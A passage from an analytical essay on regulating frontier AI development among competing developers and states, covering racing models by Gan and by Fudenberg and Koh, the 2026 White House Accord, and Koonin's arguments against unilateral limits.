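They concede that audits are more burdensome than reporting, that badly designed reporting duties could hold back innovation, and that broad whistleblower protection might help employees take trade secrets. They also favour flexible rules, including if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. A contingent limit is one such rule, but it restricts development once triggered, so it goes beyond the measures that impose almost no burden.

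Their most important concession is that preparation may stop being enough if highly transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. In the running example, when harm before effort is 10 and k is 1, an unregulated developer goes to a scale of 8 and society's payoff is −18. If the harm is irreversible, a regulator can avoid that loss only if it discovers the danger beforehand.

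## One regulated developer among rivals

The developer in the running example has no rivals, but real frontier developers compete, and a regulator may have authority over only some of them. A limit on one developer could cause it to lose customers and its technical lead to the others. It could also slow the others down, if they were hurrying mainly because they feared being overtaken. Several economists published models of this competition in 2026, all based on assumed payoffs. Nobody has measured how frontier developers respond when a rival slows down.

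### Substitutes and complements

Two developers' scales are strategic substitutes if each wants to expand less when the other expands more. This is likely when they compete for the same customers, because a developer that holds back leaves more business for its rival. Their scales are strategic complements if each wants to expand more when the other does, which is likely when both mainly fear falling behind.

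Suppose two developers both operate at a scale of 6, and a regulator then limits the first one to 2. The table shows the second developer's payoff at three possible scales.

| Second developer's scale | First developer at 6 | First developer at 2, substitutes | First developer at 2, complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

(If M is the first developer's scale, the payoffs are 9L − L²/2 − LM/2 for substitutes and 3L − L²/2 + LM/2 + 4(6 − M) for complements.)

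The second developer's best scale is 6 before the limit. After the limit, it is 8 if the two developers' scales are substitutes and 4 if they are complements. The second developer earns more in both cases because its competitor is weaker. The first developer's payoff falls from 18 to 8 with substitutes, but only to 16 with complements.

If every unit of scale does the same harm, the limit still reduces total harm in both cases. Combined scale falls from 12 to 10 for substitutes and to 6 for complements. But with substitutes, the second developer adds 2 units for the 4 that the regulator removes, so total harm rises if the second developer's models do more than twice as much harm per unit as the regulated developer's. If the danger instead depends on the most advanced model anywhere, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's race, the limit increases the danger with substitutes, because the largest scale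 rises from 6 to 8. With complements, the largest scale falls to 4. A common limit of 2 on both developers would reduce the danger whichever case applied.

A regulator that can limit only one developer may not know which case it faces. If only the furthest scale matters, a regulator using max-min would reject the limit, because the furthest scale could reach 8 with the limit but only 6 without it. Minimax regret doesn't favor either option, because the wrong choice raises the furthest scale by 2 units in both cases. The regulator would need evidence about how the rival behaves.

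### The condition for racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. In the model, three developers pass through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

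Delay can reduce the danger because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. V is the reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay. (An accumulated hazard of 0.12 means a chance of catastrophe of about 11%.) If one of N developers arrives a month sooner, it adds only V/N to the industry's hazard, because the others haven't sped up. That developer ignores the harm this does to its rivals.

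In return, the developer gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its payoff sooner. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the condition for a racing equilibrium:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule affects every developer equally, so it doesn't change their odds of winning. The developers would jointly choose to stop where V = r. In Gan's calibration, racing developers accept another month of delay only if it cuts accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

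| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the common-rule share and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when all three developers race and 69 months under the full common rule. That rule almost stops capability research, and it maximises the developers' joint payoff, not society's. It is easier to imagine a government adopting the version with at most a year's delay, but that version achieves only about 40% of the full rule's reduction in risk.

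The first row of the table is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose 50%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the developers choose 50%. In surveys of AI researchers, median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

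More competitors usually make the race worse. In the calibration, two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would put in 95% and face 81%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to leave them worse off. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed. Mergers and limits on resources can therefore help in some cases, but more resources per firm can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above the critical size.

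### A pledge that only one developer keeps

When one developer in Gan's calibration cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two respond as complements and slow from 50% to 35%, but this achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. A milder pledge has a similar result. If one developer cuts its research to 10%, the others slow to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three kept the pledge.

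Rivals might also speed up when one developer slows down. Gan shows that if all developers start at equal speeds and one slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each surviving developer keeps without winning. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with four, more than 8 times. The baseline ratio is exactly 3, so with three developers a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

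The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. A developer whose odds of winning have improved has more to lose in a catastrophe and gains proportionally less from improving them further, and both effects grow with the prize.

Even a pledge by all three developers would not last without enforcement. At the common-rule pace, one more month of delay saves far less than the 0.083 that a racing developer requires, so each would gain by speeding up again.

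### Safer research and faster racing

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when protection improves. Gan finds this effect between developers when the same amount of safety research yields more safety knowledge.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the baseline | Chance of catastrophe if developers stay at 50% | Chance after they respond | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
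| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In the first row, developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%. The risk would have fallen by 12 points from 75%, but faster racing adds back about 3. In the last row, their research share is already at the 95% maximum, so they can't go any faster. The results support the reported range of 26% to 34% and show that the developers keep most of the safety gain.

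The response reverses if safety research starts out less productive. At three quarters of the baseline, developers race at 95% and face an 89% chance of catastrophe. Raising productivity to the baseline slows them to 50%, because delay now improves safety enough to be worth the wait. Risk then falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if they had stayed at 50% throughout. A regulator would therefore need to know how productive safety research already is to predict whether improvements would speed up the race.

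These results apply to audits only if audits make safety research more productive. An audit might instead catch rule violations or push developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, capability research would climb to 75% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4%.

### When rivals can slow down together

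Fear of a shared disaster can give competitors a reason to cooperate. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at a fixed speed and can stop only once. When the risk is high enough relative to the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

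In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time. Safety research and public preparation advance at speed g, and the firms' maximum speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing at g. Its profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

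If both firms switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is below this figure, pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by racing. A firm that paces itself against a rival that always races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this second figure, racing can't last. If the hazard is between the two figures, either pattern is possible.

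With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example with these values, the hazard is 0.9, so both firms would prefer to pace themselves together. But a leader that expects its rival to keep racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing too, and only 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. A leader that slows down alone can therefore start a lasting slowdown or lose its lead for nothing, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

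In this middle range, a common limit could work partly by changing expectations, because neither firm would want to leave the slower path once both were on it. At lower hazards, the regulator would have to rely on enforcement. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing at a level of risk that society would find intolerable.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for a period before releasing them can build a lead that a rival discovers too late to undo. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range, pacing lasts only if this period is short enough, and they suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. Racing remains possible however short the period is. In the model where stopping is permanent, they found that faster detection can even do harm when firms trust each other only moderately,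 because each firm has more reason to wait for the other to stop first.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lets each developer choose its own speed. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to keep an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. It also agrees to use an outside auditor and to have an independent board committee review the audit reports.

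The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

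The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

The Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. A federal task force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, is considering whether existing liability laws could hold the companies responsible for wrongdoing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but Lau and colleagues say the form of that oversight is unclear.

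Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from arriving early. Putting its four commitments into law would make them enforceable but would still let the companies choose their own speed. This follows from the model, in which audits can't delay anything. In practice, a board that received a bad report might postpone a release, and if every board did so, the Accord would work a little like a contingent limit. But a board that postponed alone would face the same pressure as a developer that keeps a pledge when its rivals don't.

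The auditors might also help rivals trust each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden models. But competitors would need to learn how far each company had advanced internally, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results.

Companies that agreed privately on a slower pace could also face problems under competition law. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and American law generally judges such standard-setting by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. A public rule on pace would not depend on a private agreement between competitors.

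### The global frontier

A common rule works only on developers that some authority can reach. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that frontier AI development worldwide is largely beyond ordinary regulation. Koonin, a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy, accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but he objects to restraining the development of more capable models.

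His first reason is that compliance would be hard to verify. Making nuclear weapons takes large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. But a company training a language model on rented computers looks from outside like one forecasting the weather, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds. Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat, because AI brings both military and economic power. Even an honest government would struggle to maintain restraint under pressure from doctors, farmers and others who wanted better tools.

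Koonin also doubts that a national supervisor could keep its own companies under supervision. Banks submit to it because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer could move abroad or publish its models. He therefore thinks slowing Western developers without slowing others equally would be a strategic mistake presented as caution.

In the payoff table's terms, he expects foreign developers to continue when American ones stop. His case is strongest if those developers are close behind and the danger comes from the most advanced model anywhere. A country that limited only its own developers would then lose its lead without making anyone safer, and the regulator would have to count that loss as a disadvantage of restraint.

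The threat to relocate is weaker if the rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. The European Union can already restrict a model's access to its market, so a developer that moved away would still have to comply or lose its European customers. Restricting market access does not let a regulator control a secret military project or a model that a developer has already published.

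A country could also use a national rule to slow its domestic race without losing its lead. If foreign rivals were a year behind and did not speed up, the country could delay all its own developers by up to a year. In Gan's calibration, a rule with that deadline lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The calibration leaves out the risks that foreign developers would still add.

Gan also considers requiring developers to publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would slow to the common-rule pace. But the findings would also reach foreign developers, and the model includes only the risk of losing control over AI, not the risk that people might use the findings to cause harm.

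Monitoring computing power would partly solve the verification problem. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, but training a frontier model takes far more chips and electricity, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. They would still have to find out what the chips were being used for. The supply of chips is also hard to control. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped to get around the restrictions.

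Some writers think rival states could agree to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) argues that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. He adds that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, so cooperation would serve each side's interests better. Koonin acknowledges that the historian Niall Ferguson also recommends that the United States and China move quickly to détente, based on arms control for AI.

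The disagreement depends on what governments believe about the danger. Koonin compares AI to greenhouse gases, where each country gains by leaving restraint to others. If governments instead feared a disaster that would ruin them all, each might prefer to stop if the others did, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case. They would still need a way to detect cheating before it gave any country a decisive lead, and inspections intrusive enough to do that might expose commercial and military secrets.

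Koonin supports narrow agreements where cheating is easier to detect and countries give up little by complying, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He would also have domestic developers give a government body confidential access to their test results and incident reports, and he sees merit in letting officials require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. A regulator with those powers could learn a lot about domestic developers, but it would have no authority over the foreign rivals whose response determines whether a one-sided limit works.
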